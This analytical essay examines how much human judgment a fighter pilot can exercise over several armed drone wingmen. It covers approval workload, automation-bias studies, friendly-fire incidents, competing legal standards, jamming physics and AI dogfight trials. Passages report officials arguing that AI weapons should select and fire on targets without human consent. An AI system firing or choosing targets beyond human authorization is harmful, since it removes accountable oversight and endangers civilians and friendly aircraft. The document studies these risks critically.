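| 2 | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 3 | 24 seconds | None (4 seconds short) |
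| 4 | 32 seconds | None (12 seconds short) |
| 8 | 64 seconds | None (44 seconds short) |

To answer four CCAs on time, the pilot would have to spend at most 5 seconds on each request and do nothing else. These times are illustrative, and most of a flight would involve no requests. But requests are likely to come in bursts, because the CCAs will tend to meet an enemy formation together.

A burst can't last long if the pilot approves most of the requests, because the CCAs run out of missiles. Four Furies with two missiles each can fire eight times. If their requests arrive 5 seconds apart, the eighth arrives 35 seconds after the first, but the pilot doesn't finish judging it until 64 seconds after the first. During that 29-second wait, two groups of jets flying towards each other at 250 metres per second each would get 14.5 kilometres closer together. Refusals prolong the burst, because a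 refused request takes as much judgment as an approved one but uses no missile.

Many routine tasks can wait. For example, a CCA without a next waypoint can fly in circles. But a chance to shoot expires, and the enemy may fire first, so a pilot who falls behind has a strong reason to spend less time on each request to fire. The aircraft's records would show a human approval for every missile whether the pilot took eight seconds or one.

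### Four wingmen in a simulator

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested what happens when the software gives such a pilot bad advice. Both work for CAE USA, the simulator company that funded the experiment. They put 28 people in an F-16 simulator with a tablet in the cockpit. Half were military pilots averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and the rest had little or no flying experience.

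Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes with four CCAs, trying to destroy enemy air defenses. Every mission had five tracks, some real targets and some decoys. The software combined the CCAs' sensor data into a confidence score for each track. Under the rules, a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. The experimenters made some of the scores misleading. Participants could check a score against the data from individual CCAs, but that took time.

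Participants identified tracks much less accurately in missions where the software's recommendations were bad or started badly, even though they noticed that something was wrong and did not simply approve whatever it proposed. They followed fewer recommendations in those missions, and their average trust was 2.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.8 in the better missions.

Participants' trust depended heavily on the first few recommendations and did not change significantly when the accuracy changed later in a mission. This is worrying because a pilot may keep trusting a CCA that identifies the first few aircraft correctly and then meets a decoy its software has never seen.

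Combat would probably make bad advice harder to spot. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, while a pilot who has shot down the wrong aircraft may not find out until after landing. The experiment also provides little evidence about how many CCAs are too many, because every mission had four. Some missions added the task of avoiding fishing boats that turned hostile, but this made little difference, and Scielzo and Lin suspect that the task was too easy. The results should also be treated with some caution because the paper's table and text differ on which recommendations were wrong in two of the four missions.

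An earlier study also used four simulated CCAs, which thirteen experienced fighter pilots watched for errors. Nordot's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that four of the six scenarios included an unreliable drone. The study was also about trust, so it doesn't establish that one pilot can safely supervise four aircraft.

Studies of other kinds of drone operation have found higher numbers. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) found that an experienced operator can supervise up to 15 drones efficiently. In the *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), pilots who supervise delivery drones for the company Wing kept good or very good situational awareness as the number of drones changed. The paper claims to "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse.

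That claim is reasonable for highly automated deliveries but does not carry over to armed CCAs. The pilot of a delivery drone rarely has to make a decision, and never one about whether to kill someone. Even Porat and colleagues moved from asking how many drones one operator can control to how best to share missions among several operators.

*Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response* describes a simulation closer to a fighter pilot's job. A pilot assigned tasks to as many as seven drones and sometimes used their sensors to identify a target as friendly or hostile. But the experimenters laid out the targets like the numbers on a clock face so that the pilot didn't have to memorize where they were, and enemy fighters won't be in such a predictable arrangement.

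### The Patriots of 2003

People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed this in a simulated flying task. People with a mostly reliable automated aid missed problems that the aid did not report. They also followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which were always accurate, contradicted it.

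In the best-known military case, Patriot batteries shot down a Tornado and an F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew received no friendly reply to its coded radio query. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The software mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

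Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, attribute a series of such incidents to excessive trust. The Patriot had a human in the loop, but they argue that this trust made it a fully autonomous weapon in practice. They also mention poor understanding of the system, weak training, combat pressure and too little time to think.

Trust cannot be the whole explanation, because the software's label and the missing reply would have misled a sceptical crew too. Iraq's air force stayed on the ground during the war, so a crew that knew it was looking at an aircraft would have had a strong reason to hold fire. The crew lost that reason when the software wrongly labelled the aircraft a missile, because Iraq was firing missiles.

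In some ways a CCA pilot would be worse off than a Patriot crew, who worked as a team and did not have to fly. A pilot with four CCAs might get four requests in the time the crew had for one. But the pilot might be able to use the fighter's own radar as a second check.

If all four CCAs run the same identification software, the same flaw may lead them all to mistake the unidentified aircraft, E, for an enemy. The pilot would see four matching labels and might feel more confident than with one, although the other three add little evidence.

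### Better displays

A display that shows the right information in the right place saves time without changing who decides. In July 2026, the British company BAE Systems unveiled Project Intuity, a prototype helmet whose visor has twice the display area of current ones, Military Times reported. The helmet combines head tracking with sound that seems to come from a particular direction. The company wants it to reduce the need to look down at cockpit instruments. If such a display cut each judgment from 8 seconds to 6, the judgments for three CCAs would take 18 seconds in every 20, which is just possible for a pilot who does almost nothing else, but those for four would take 24 seconds, more than the pilot has.

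BAE also wants the system to filter information and present only what matters most. Some filtering is unavoidable because, as Hayhurst and colleagues point out, a 14-inch tablet cannot show everything a group of CCAs collects. But filtering can move part of the decision to whoever designs the filter. If the software leaves out a weak sign that E is an airliner, the pilot will make a quick but badly informed judgment. A useful display would show the evidence against a shot along with the evidence for it.

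Hayhurst and colleagues go further and suggest connecting CCAs to the pilot's nervous system through a brain-computer interface. That might save the second it takes to press a button, but the pilot would probably still need just as long to think.

Software can also help with planning. Heilemann and Schulte, in *Experimental Evaluation of an Adaptive Planning Assistance System*, tested an assistant with German Air Force pilots who were directing several drones from a crewed aircraft. Depending on its setting, the assistant gave a hint, simplified the task or took it over. A hint leaves the decision with the pilot. A takeover saves the pilot the most work, but only because the software decides instead. That is harmless for choosing a route around a mountain, but letting the software give consent to fire would break the Air Force's July promise.

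### More people

A second crew member adds time for judgment. OPL, a flight research laboratory at the University of Iowa, describes a test in which a "battle manager" in the cockpit used a touchscreen to command aircraft flown by AI (OPL, 2024). A crew member who only handles requests could spend the full 20 seconds of each 20-second period on them, which is enough for two CCAs in the example above. Four CCAs would also need 12 seconds of the pilot's time in each period.

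The remedy suits a two-seat fighter such as the F-15E but does little for the first CCAs. Trevithick reports that F-22 pilots are due to be the first to control them from the air, and the F-22, like the F-35, has only one seat.

A larger aircraft could carry several controllers. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares control from a fighter, from an airborne radar and command aircraft, and from a command center on the ground. It favors the mission leader in the cockpit when a mission needs quick adjustments, and a command center when planners want to concentrate many aircraft on one objective. In one of its examples, commanders pull CCAs away from a group of F-35s to protect a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away, leaving the F-35 pilots to continue at greater risk.

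More controllers reduce the work each person has to do, so this remedy adds human judgment. It also moves the decision to people farther from the fight. They may see the overall air battle, including civilian traffic, better than the F-22 pilot does, but they depend on a longer radio link. Kunkel said in 2025 that a CCA is less likely to lose contact if its controller is in an aircraft beside it.

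Control could also pass from one person to another during a fight. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to exchange control of drones seamlessly, according to Trevithick. If a fighter pilot takes over two Furies from a controller, the pilot and the controller may each assume that the other has checked whether E is hostile.

### Fewer orders

Giving one order to a group saves the most time. In the experiment with three to six or more drones, the software grouped the drones into teams and took over some of the coordination, so participants could direct a team instead of each drone. A fighter pilot could also direct CCAs as a team, and could treat A, B, C and D as one target.

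If the four enemy fighters took off together and are flying in formation, part of the time saved is justified, because much of the evidence that A is hostile also applies to B and the pilot doesn't have to weigh it four times. One careful look at the group might take 15 seconds instead of 32. But the rest of the time is saved by not checking each fighter again just before a missile is fired at it. If D turns for home before the launch, either the software has to detect the turn or the pilot has to be watching.

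Monitoring the drones also takes the pilot's attention. Dudek and Schulte, in *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, point out that in most designs a pilot who delegates a task must then monitor what the drones do, while the situation in air combat can change within minutes. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a research survey, cites a finding that frequent replanning by automation increases operators' workload. Requiring the pilot to approve each new division of targets uses up much of the time saved by the group order, but without that requirement the software makes those choices.

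The Air Force could also limit how many CCAs in a group carry missiles. Kelly suggested in 2023 that the first CCAs should probably have some kind of electronic warfare mission, such as jamming. A pilot who leads two armed CCAs and four that carry sensors would get requests to fire from only two of them. Judging those requests would still take 16 seconds of every 20, and the other four CCAs would need some attention too, especially if jamming also required the pilot's approval. The limit would reduce the number of requests without handing any of the decisions to software, but the formation would carry four missiles instead of twelve.

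## What counts as appropriate judgment over several armed aircraft at once?

Suppose an F-22 pilot leads four Furies, each carrying two AIM-120s, towards enemy fighters A, B, C and D. The pilot studies the formation, concludes that it is hostile and orders an attack on those four aircraft. Software assigns the missiles to targets. Half a minute later, two missiles are on their way to A and B, another is due to launch at C in ten seconds, and an unidentified aircraft, E, enters the area.

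The directive calls for "appropriate" judgment but doesn't specify how much. Some people think the pilot and the commander have already exercised enough. Others think a person must judge every target. A third group wants limits on the weapon as well as supervision, and a fourth cares most about whether somebody can fairly be held responsible for the result.

E is in danger even if the software never selects it as a target. E can fly about 15 kilometres during a missile's one-minute flight to C, so it could be well clear of C at launch but right beside C when the missile's own radar switches on.

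### Judgment before launch

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, Horowitz (2025) describes appropriate judgment as an informed human decision before the use of force. Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 update, wants officials to stop talking about humans in, on or out of the loop. He thinks this language wrongly implies that someone watches a weapon continuously, which isn't true even of many ordinary weapons.

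In his account, two people exercise judgment over the Phalanx gun: the commander who authorizes its use to protect the ship, and the operator who switches it to automatic. Neither has to assess each incoming missile. He also imagines a second generation of CCAs with orders to attack enemy bombers. A commander authorizes the mission, the aircraft fire once their software identifies a bomber, and the commander is accountable for the result. Testing would first have to show that the software can pick out the right aircraft.

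By this standard, the F-22 pilot has exercised more than enough judgment over A, B, C and D. Nobody would have to look at E either, as long as the commander knew what traffic to expect and tests had shown that the software does not attack such aircraft.

But nobody can judge an aircraft that has not arrived yet. Sari (2026) makes a legal argument from this objection in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Additional Protocol I, a treaty on the conduct of war, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but Sari notes that the duty is also part of customary law. He divides it into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and establishing which individual object is the target. He argues that an operator cannot fulfill this duty when switching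 on a weapon that has yet to find its target, because the duty concerns the actual object the weapon will attack.

Sari's argument is a weak objection to an order to attack targets A, B, C and D, because an operator who selects a target in advance can verify it before launch. The argument matters if the software is allowed to add target E.

Horowitz argues in defense that pilots already fire missiles they cannot call back. He describes a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target after launch, out of contact with anyone. As with an AIM-120, a commander has authorized the attack and a person has fired the missile, and the only difference is a more capable seeker. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* also supports him. It reviews what states do and say, and concludes that the law does not currently require human judgment in selecting and attacking targets.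 Sari doesn't flatly contradict this, since he describes how people and machines might share the work of verification.

The comparison with a missile fits a shot at an aircraft the pilot has chosen much better than it fits a Fury that may attack whatever appears over the next ten minutes. Judgment before launch therefore seems adequate for the four fighters but not for E.

### A judgment on every target

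Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on autonomous weapons. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, ranks human control in five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
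4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

Sharkey considers level 1 ideal and level 2 potentially acceptable, and rejects the rest. He would therefore reject shot-by-shot consent if the Fury proposes each target and the pilot only approves it, because that is level 3, even though it sounds like the most cautious scheme. Target designation, in which the pilot picks from the tracks on a display, is level 2. He could accept that if the pilot had time to deliberate, though he warns that people tend to take the top item on a ranked list.

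His reasons come from psychology. People thinking quickly and automatically resolve ambiguity without noticing it, invent intentions, favour whatever somebody suggests and overlook missing evidence. A hurried pilot who sees E marked in red might take it for a fifth fighter coming to help the others and never ask whether it has answered a radio call. Sharkey cites an experiment by Mary Cummings with software for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate.

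Under Sharkey's conditions, the pilot would have to consider A, B, C and D individually, notice E, and have the time and means to stop the shot at C. Annett and Giordano, who work in the American defense establishment but give their own views, reach a similar position in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025). They would give software more freedom to sort sensor data but require immediate human evaluation and approval when it designates or engages a target.

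Some of these requirements are hard to reconcile with ordinary air combat. Sharkey asks for "full contextual and situational awareness", which few fighter pilots have ever had. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, point out that a fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors and computers. They hold that such a pilot is still in control.

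The objection is a good reason to drop the word "full", but not to drop Sharkey's demand for enough time to refuse. A pilot in a lone fighter can spend that time on one shot, but someone supervising four Furies may get four requests at once. Annett and Giordano concede that human approval causes delay, but argue that the delay allows better discernment. The delay is acceptable when the targets are bombers still some minutes from firing, but not when a missile is about to hit.

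### Limits as well as supervision

The British campaign group Article 36, which introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", asks for such control over "individual attacks" in its background paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons (Article 36, 2016). The group accepts that one attack may involve several shots at several targets, but it says the attack must have boundaries in space, time or concept, and that a machine may not start another attack without a new human judgment. The group would therefore probably accept a single order against A, B, C and D more readily than Sharkey would. An attack on E would be a new attack and would need a new human judgment.

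The advocacy group Article 36 worries that autonomy will broaden the meaning of "attack" until one approval covers a whole operation. An order to clear a block of airspace until noon could lead to dozens of shots, and a commander might judge the order lawful overall even though some of those shots were unlawful.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, sets out more detailed limits. Its definition in ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) excludes weapons whose only autonomy lies in functions such as locking on to targets that somebody has already defined. The order against the four fighters would probably fall outside it. If the software could also choose E, the Furies would be autonomous weapons, and the ICRC would allow them only under these conditions:

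- They attack only objects that are military by nature, a category that includes fighter jets.
- Their area, their time and the number of strikes are limited.
- No civilians or civilian objects are present.
- A person supervises effectively and can intervene and switch them off in time.

Whoever activates such a weapon would also have to assess in advance every strike it might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. The pilot would therefore have to consider E before E exists. The ICRC does not regard advance instructions as sufficient precautions by themselves, because the law also requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. It adds that a weapon's speed does not excuse attackers from taking precautions. The law may require them to use a different weapon if it would let a person intervene and so reduce the harm to civilians.

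Horowitz writes that the US government also opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies an unrealistic degree of supervision, one that many existing guided weapons would not meet. Article 36 responds to the complaint that the phrase is vague by arguing that "appropriate" is just as vague until someone specifies what it involves.

In a 2015 paper with Scharre, Horowitz himself helped to show that the phrase can be realistic. The paper reduced it to three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and testing and training give them effective control of the weapon. A pilot firing an AIM-120 beyond visual range can meet all three.

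But that version contains none of the ICRC's fixed limits on targets, area and duration, so it is much closer to the Pentagon's position than to the ICRC's. The ICRC derives its limits from existing law but acknowledges that states disagree about what that law requires. It wants a new treaty to settle the matter, so for now the limits are partly a proposal.

### Someone who can fairly answer for it

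Pentagon officials often say that commanders remain responsible. Horowitz and Scharre describe the "accountability gap" that makes critics doubt this. If a weapon malfunctions and hits something nobody chose, its developers, testers and commander have all contributed, but perhaps none of them is responsible for hitting that target.

Roff and Moyes argue in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that identifiable people must be able to intervene and must face consequences if they do not. The main responsibility may fall on the person who activates the system, but Roff and Moyes would also hold the organizations that produced it accountable. Annett and Giordano want an unbroken chain of responsibility from the system's designers to the people who supervise it in the field. Under the directive, personnel similarly remain responsible for the development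 and use of AI in weapons.

Suppose the missile meant for C hits E, an airliner. The pilot approved an attack on four fighters and may never have seen E. The planner who allowed an attack near an air route had a better chance of preventing the accident, as did the engineers whose software kept firing after a new aircraft appeared. Blaming the pilot would be fair only if the display had shown E in time to stop the shot; otherwise, investigators mainly learn from the approval who authorized the attack.

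This standard comes too late to help the passengers. A general can also accept responsibility in advance for almost anything, because he or she faces no consequences unless something goes wrong. Roff and Moyes argue that people behave more carefully when they know they will have to answer for what they do. That is plausible only if investigators can find out what each person knew.

Fairness also requires most of what Sharkey and the ICRC ask for, because nobody can fairly answer for a shot without some information about it and some chance to prevent it. Responsibility is therefore more useful for testing an arrangement than for designing one. Horowitz's commander can fairly answer for the second-generation CCAs if somebody has told him how often their software mistakes an airliner for a bomber and what civilian traffic to expect.

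### Air combat far from civilians

Perhaps these requirements can be less strict in the air. Horowitz suggests as a rule of thumb that autonomous weapons are easier to use responsibly on a "cleaner" battlefield. He finds it easier to imagine software that accurately targets ships or planes than software that judges whether a particular person is a combatant. By this argument, a pilot with four Furies over the open ocean can supervise them less closely than someone whose drones are hunting vehicles in a town.

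The critics' own work supports part of this. The ICRC considers objects that are military by nature far easier to recognize than, for example, utility trucks borrowed by soldiers. Its earlier paper, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, calls the type of target perhaps the most important factor and finds the ethical concerns most acute when weapons target people directly. Article 36 accepts that a large area at sea may be easier to understand than a smaller one on land.

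Airliners and friendly aircraft share the sky with enemy fighters, and beyond visual range they all appear as tracks on a display. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter. Some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's recorded data showed it climbing. The Patriot crews of 2003 and the F-15 pilots of 1994 also misidentified friendly aircraft, and the sky was not especially crowded in any of these cases.

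A target in the air usually has nobody else near it, so the pilot of the F-22 can worry less about bystanders than somebody attacking a town. The harder task is confirming that the target has been labeled correctly, which needs just as much care as it does on the ground. Lighter supervision makes most sense where commanders have closed the airspace to civilians and know where every friendly aircraft is. Even that knowledge goes out of date, and faster when the area is large or the attack is long.

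### Telling judgment from a formality

Annett and Giordano want an archive of what the system did and what its operators entered. The Air Force could search such an archive for several signs that a pilot was really exercising judgment.

The most obvious evidence of judgment is the time the pilot spends on each decision. Approving a request within a second suggests reflex, but the pilot may have been studying the track for two minutes before the request appeared. Comparing decision times for easy and hard requests is more useful. A pilot who takes three seconds over a clear target and twelve over an ambiguous one is probably thinking, while a pilot who takes one second over each probably isn't.

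The refusal rate is also easy to misread, because a good pilot will refuse nothing if every request is sound. The Air Force could address this by including bad requests in a simulator. Suppose that 20 of 200 requests are bad. A pilot who approves everything is right 180 times, or 90% of the time. A pilot who refuses 18 of the bad requests and mistakenly refuses 9 of the good ones is right 189 times, or 94.5% of the time. Overall accuracy therefore understates how much better the second pilot is at catching bad requests.

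Investigators would also need to know whether the pilot could see reasons to doubt a label, such as E's altitude and the nearest air route, or only a red symbol. Roff and Moyes ask for displays designed for "the practical user and not for an ideal user in a lab". In combat, that user is also flying a fighter. Annett and Giordano want warnings to be noticeable and early enough for a person to respond before harm occurs. If E appears without a warning, investigators can't infer consent from the pilot's silence about it.

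The last sign is whether the pilot can still stop the attack. Operators can redirect newer Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, but an AIM-120 is much harder to recall after launch. The pilot probably can't recall the missiles already flying towards A and B, and so can stop only the shots at C and D. If the shot at C is ten seconds away and the pilot needs eight seconds to judge E, two seconds remain to send an order to hold fire. If the shot were only five seconds away, the order would arrive too late.

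One remedy is for the software to hold fire automatically and wait for the pilot whenever a new, unidentified aircraft comes within about 15 kilometres of a target, the distance such an aircraft could cover during the missile's flight. The software would only have to recognise that nobody had judged E yet, not determine what E is. This should satisfy Article 36, and the pilot could fairly be held responsible for what happened next. Horowitz might find the hold unnecessary if testing had gone well.

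The hold would also give enemy fighters a chance to shoot first, and an enemy who learned of the rule could send cheap decoys to trigger it. The pilot would therefore need a way to override the hold. If records showed that pilots overrode nearly every hold within a second, they would be doing so by reflex.

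## Will jamming and enemy autonomy force humans out of the decision?

Jamming and enemy autonomy may well force the Air Force to stop approving each missile separately. They are much weaker reasons for letting a CCA choose its own targets. The argument for full delegation usually runs as follows:

1. In a war with a capable enemy, jamming will cut the links between CCAs and the people who direct them.
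2. A CCA that has to wait for consent will then be useless, or the enemy will shoot it down.
3. An enemy whose aircraft do not wait for consent will fire first.
4. The United States must therefore let its own aircraft decide when to fire and at whom.

The conclusion combines two decisions. A pilot can let software choose the moment to fire and still choose the target.

### Who makes the argument

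Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, argued in December 2023 that humans react too slowly to compete with AI in combat. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he told the Reagan National Defense Forum, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* (2023). He accepted that people could watch what the AI was doing but said they would lose if they tried to intervene. Breaking Defense reported that he had just had a briefing from DARPA on combat between crewed and uncrewed fighters. The AI "wins routinely", he said, because the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and the AI needs a microsecond.

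Kendall still wants people to answer for the results. At the same forum he dismissed the idea of a rogue robot that shoots everything in sight, according to Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says* (2023). *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* (2026), an extract from his book, proposes a legal duty for everyone from the designers to the political leaders to make sure autonomous weapons obey the law of armed conflict. In some cases they would be liable even without proof of negligence. Kendall doubts that anyone can stop these weapons or slow them much.

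Horowitz's argument relies more on jamming. He writes that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because the US military is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific "without reliable communications". He also cites the war in Ukraine, where electronic warfare has disrupted remotely piloted drones.

Other senior officers agree that speed matters but do not accept the conclusion. General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, told the same forum a year after Kendall that the future lay in "the most effective human-machine teaming". He thought an air force of drones that choose their own targets would not serve the country's interests, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Leaders See ‘Human-Machine Teams’—Not Robots—as Future of Airpower*. When Lieutenant General Cropsey warned about pilots' workload in December 2026, he also said that winning means making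 decisions much faster than the enemy, Trevithick reports. His remedy was to give the person in the fight a simpler set of decisions.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what American forces attack. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report.

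A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and predicts a change to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Kendall gave the same two reasons. The passages Bloomberg quoted do not mention jamming.

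If a CCA's AI initiated actions while a human monitored it, the arrangement would resemble supervised defense, but applied to attack. A completely autonomous CCA would not need the pilot to watch it.

"May require" is a forecast, and the doctrine does not approve any weapon. An autonomous attack mode for the Fury would still need the senior review. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. An appendix cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. When Bloomberg asked about this, the Pentagon replied with its June assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

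The chapter still matters because doctrine shapes what officers train for and ask industry to build. But it covers all kinds of targeting, including strikes on buildings that planners may study for days, so it is weak evidence of what the Air Force intends for CCAs.

AI can also speed up human decisions without replacing them. The doctrine suggests using it to compare target data from several platforms. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could check a proposed target against public sources, such as Google Maps, and flag anything odd for a person to review. Software could also compare the unidentified aircraft, E, with civilian flight plans in well under a second, which would give the pilot better information and more time to use it.

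### How much time consent costs

If the Furies and the enemy fighters start 60 kilometres apart and approach each other at a combined 600 metres per second, they meet in 100 seconds. The table compares that time, and the times from shorter distances, with the 8 seconds a pilot needs to judge a request in the earlier example.

| Distance apart | Time until they meet | Share taken by one 8-second judgment |
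|---|---|---|
| 60 km | 100 seconds | 8% |
| 20 km | 33 seconds | 24% |
| 10 km | 17 seconds | 48% |
| 2 km | 3 seconds | More than all of it |

At long range, waiting for the pilot's consent may not delay the shot. If the F-22's sensors detect the enemy at 100 kilometres and a missile is worth firing at 60, the pilot has 67 seconds to choose targets before the first useful shot. Under target designation, a Fury can then fire as soon as its target comes within range, as quickly as an aircraft that can fire without permission.

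Even if approval comes late, a drone may still shoot down its attacker. Suppose an enemy fighter fires at a Fury from 60 kilometres and the Fury fires back 8 seconds later. Each aircraft flies at 300 metres per second, each missile averages one kilometre per second, and neither aircraft turns away. The enemy's missile arrives after 46 seconds. The Fury's missile arrives only about 4 seconds after that, because the aircraft were closer together when it was fired. When the Fury is destroyed, its missile is less than 6 kilometres from the enemy fighter and has probably switched on its own radar, so the enemy may well lose a pilot in exchange for a drone.

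Real pilots do turn away, and a few seconds can then determine who escapes. Approval also takes far longer than 8 seconds if simultaneous requests from several Furies form a queue. Speed is therefore a good argument against requiring one pilot to approve every missile from four aircraft, although group designation would already remove most of the queue.

The argument is strongest in a dogfight, where two fighters turn around each other within a few kilometres and a chance to shoot may last about a second. A pilot in another jet could not approve each shot in time. The few tenths of a second that Kendall mentioned matter there because, at 600 metres per second, three tenths of a second is 180 metres, which is enough to spoil a gun shot. At a range of 60 kilometres, 180 metres is only 0.3% of the distance.

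But the pilot could designate fighter A before the dogfight begins and let the software choose when to fire. The directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to work this way. However fast the aircraft turn, the software will still be firing at the target the pilot chose, provided it does not confuse A with another aircraft.

This is harder if a new aircraft, E, appears 2 kilometres from a dogfight, because nobody has time to judge whether it is an enemy. The Fury can ignore E and risk being shot down, or the software can make that judgment. Ignoring E might mean losing an uncrewed aircraft, while shooting at it might kill a friendly pilot.

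Incoming missiles leave even less time to decide. Breaking Defense cites the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, which are a precedent for letting software select targets. They are a better precedent for shooting at missiles than for hunting fighters, though Kendall is right that a defensive weapon can also destroy an airliner.

His claim that anyone who intervenes will lose is too broad. A supervisor who takes over the flying in the middle of a dogfight probably would lose, but canceling a shot at E because it is an airliner gives the enemy no advantage.

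### What the dogfight trials tested

The claim that AI beats pilots comes from a series of trials that began in simulators. In August 2020, software from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none in a DARPA contest. The fights allowed only guns, and the simulator gave the software its opponent's exact position.

In 2023, AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in close-range fights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that when Kendall rode in the X-62A in May 2024, it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. Kendall's remark that the AI routinely wins came between these two events, and it is unclear whether he meant fights in the air or in simulators.

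In April 2026, an infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a crewed T-38 trainer, and an AI agent used the data to steer towards it. Lockheed Martin, which makes the sensor, says the agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, as reported in El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. This was a harder test of perception than the 2020 contest, because the agent had to work from what a sensor could detect.

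In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown an F-16 from the ordinary fleet that had been converted under the VENOM program. *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that a test pilot stays in the cockpit and can take control with a switch. DARPA's program manager told Shephard that the agency plans to progress from one aircraft to several (*AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*).

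By September 2026, AI was routinely flying mock dogfights, and DARPA's next step was combat beyond visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. The best evidence for AI's superiority therefore comes from dogfights, which the first CCAs should mostly avoid because they carry the AIM-120, a missile made for combat beyond visual range.

Software went from a simulator to routine dogfights in six years, so it may soon handle long-range tactics well too. But in each of these dogfights and intercepts, the AI had one known opponent. It could win without working out whether an unidentified aircraft was an airliner, which is the decision people most want to keep under human control.

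### How hard it is to cut the link

A jammer works by drowning a signal in noise at the receiver. Three things mainly determine whether it succeeds: power, distance and the direction in which the receiving antenna points. Engineers compare the strength of the jamming with the strength of the signal:

jamming ÷ signal = (jammer's power ÷ sender's power) × (sender's distance ÷ jammer's distance)² × (antenna's sensitivity towards the jammer ÷ its sensitivity towards the sender)

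Suppose an F-22 is 20 kilometres behind a Fury and an enemy jammer is 200 kilometres ahead of it. If both transmit towards the Fury with equal power, the F-22's signal arrives 100 times stronger because the jammer is ten times farther away. If the Fury also has a directional antenna that points back at the F-22 and is 1,000 times less sensitive towards the front, the jammer needs 100,000 times the F-22's power for the two signals to be equally strong at the Fury. A large ground jammer might well be hundreds of times more powerful than a fighter's radio, but 100,000 times is much harder to achieve.

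The Fury's reports to the pilot are easier to jam. The F-22's antenna has to point forward at the Fury, so it may also point straight at the jammer beyond. In that case the Fury's signal loses its directional advantage and keeps only the advantage of distance, a factor of only about 120. The pilot could still send orders but might lose the Fury's picture of the target and have to judge from the F-22's own sensors. Flying the Fury off to one side would restore some of the directional advantage.

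Distance puts control by satellite at a greater disadvantage against jamming. A satellite in geostationary orbit, where it stays above one point on the equator, is about 36,000 kilometres up. The jammer in this example is 180 times closer to the Fury, which gives the jammer's signal an advantage of about 32,000 times before accounting for antennas. Satellites compensate with large antennas, and the Fury's antenna would point at the sky, away from a jammer near the horizon. But an enemy can also jam the satellite's receiver from a great distance. Delay matters less. A request and its reply would take about half a second by satellite, compared with much less than a thousandth of a second between the two jets.

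The Air Force has reasons to want satellite links as well as line-of-sight ones, since a satellite lets a controller work from thousands of kilometres away. In one 2026 demonstration, a pilot in a parked F-35 commanded an MQ-20 for three and a half hours with equipment for both line-of-sight and longer-range links, according to Airforce Technology's *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo*. The article does not mention jamming, so the demonstration is little evidence of how well either link would work in a war.

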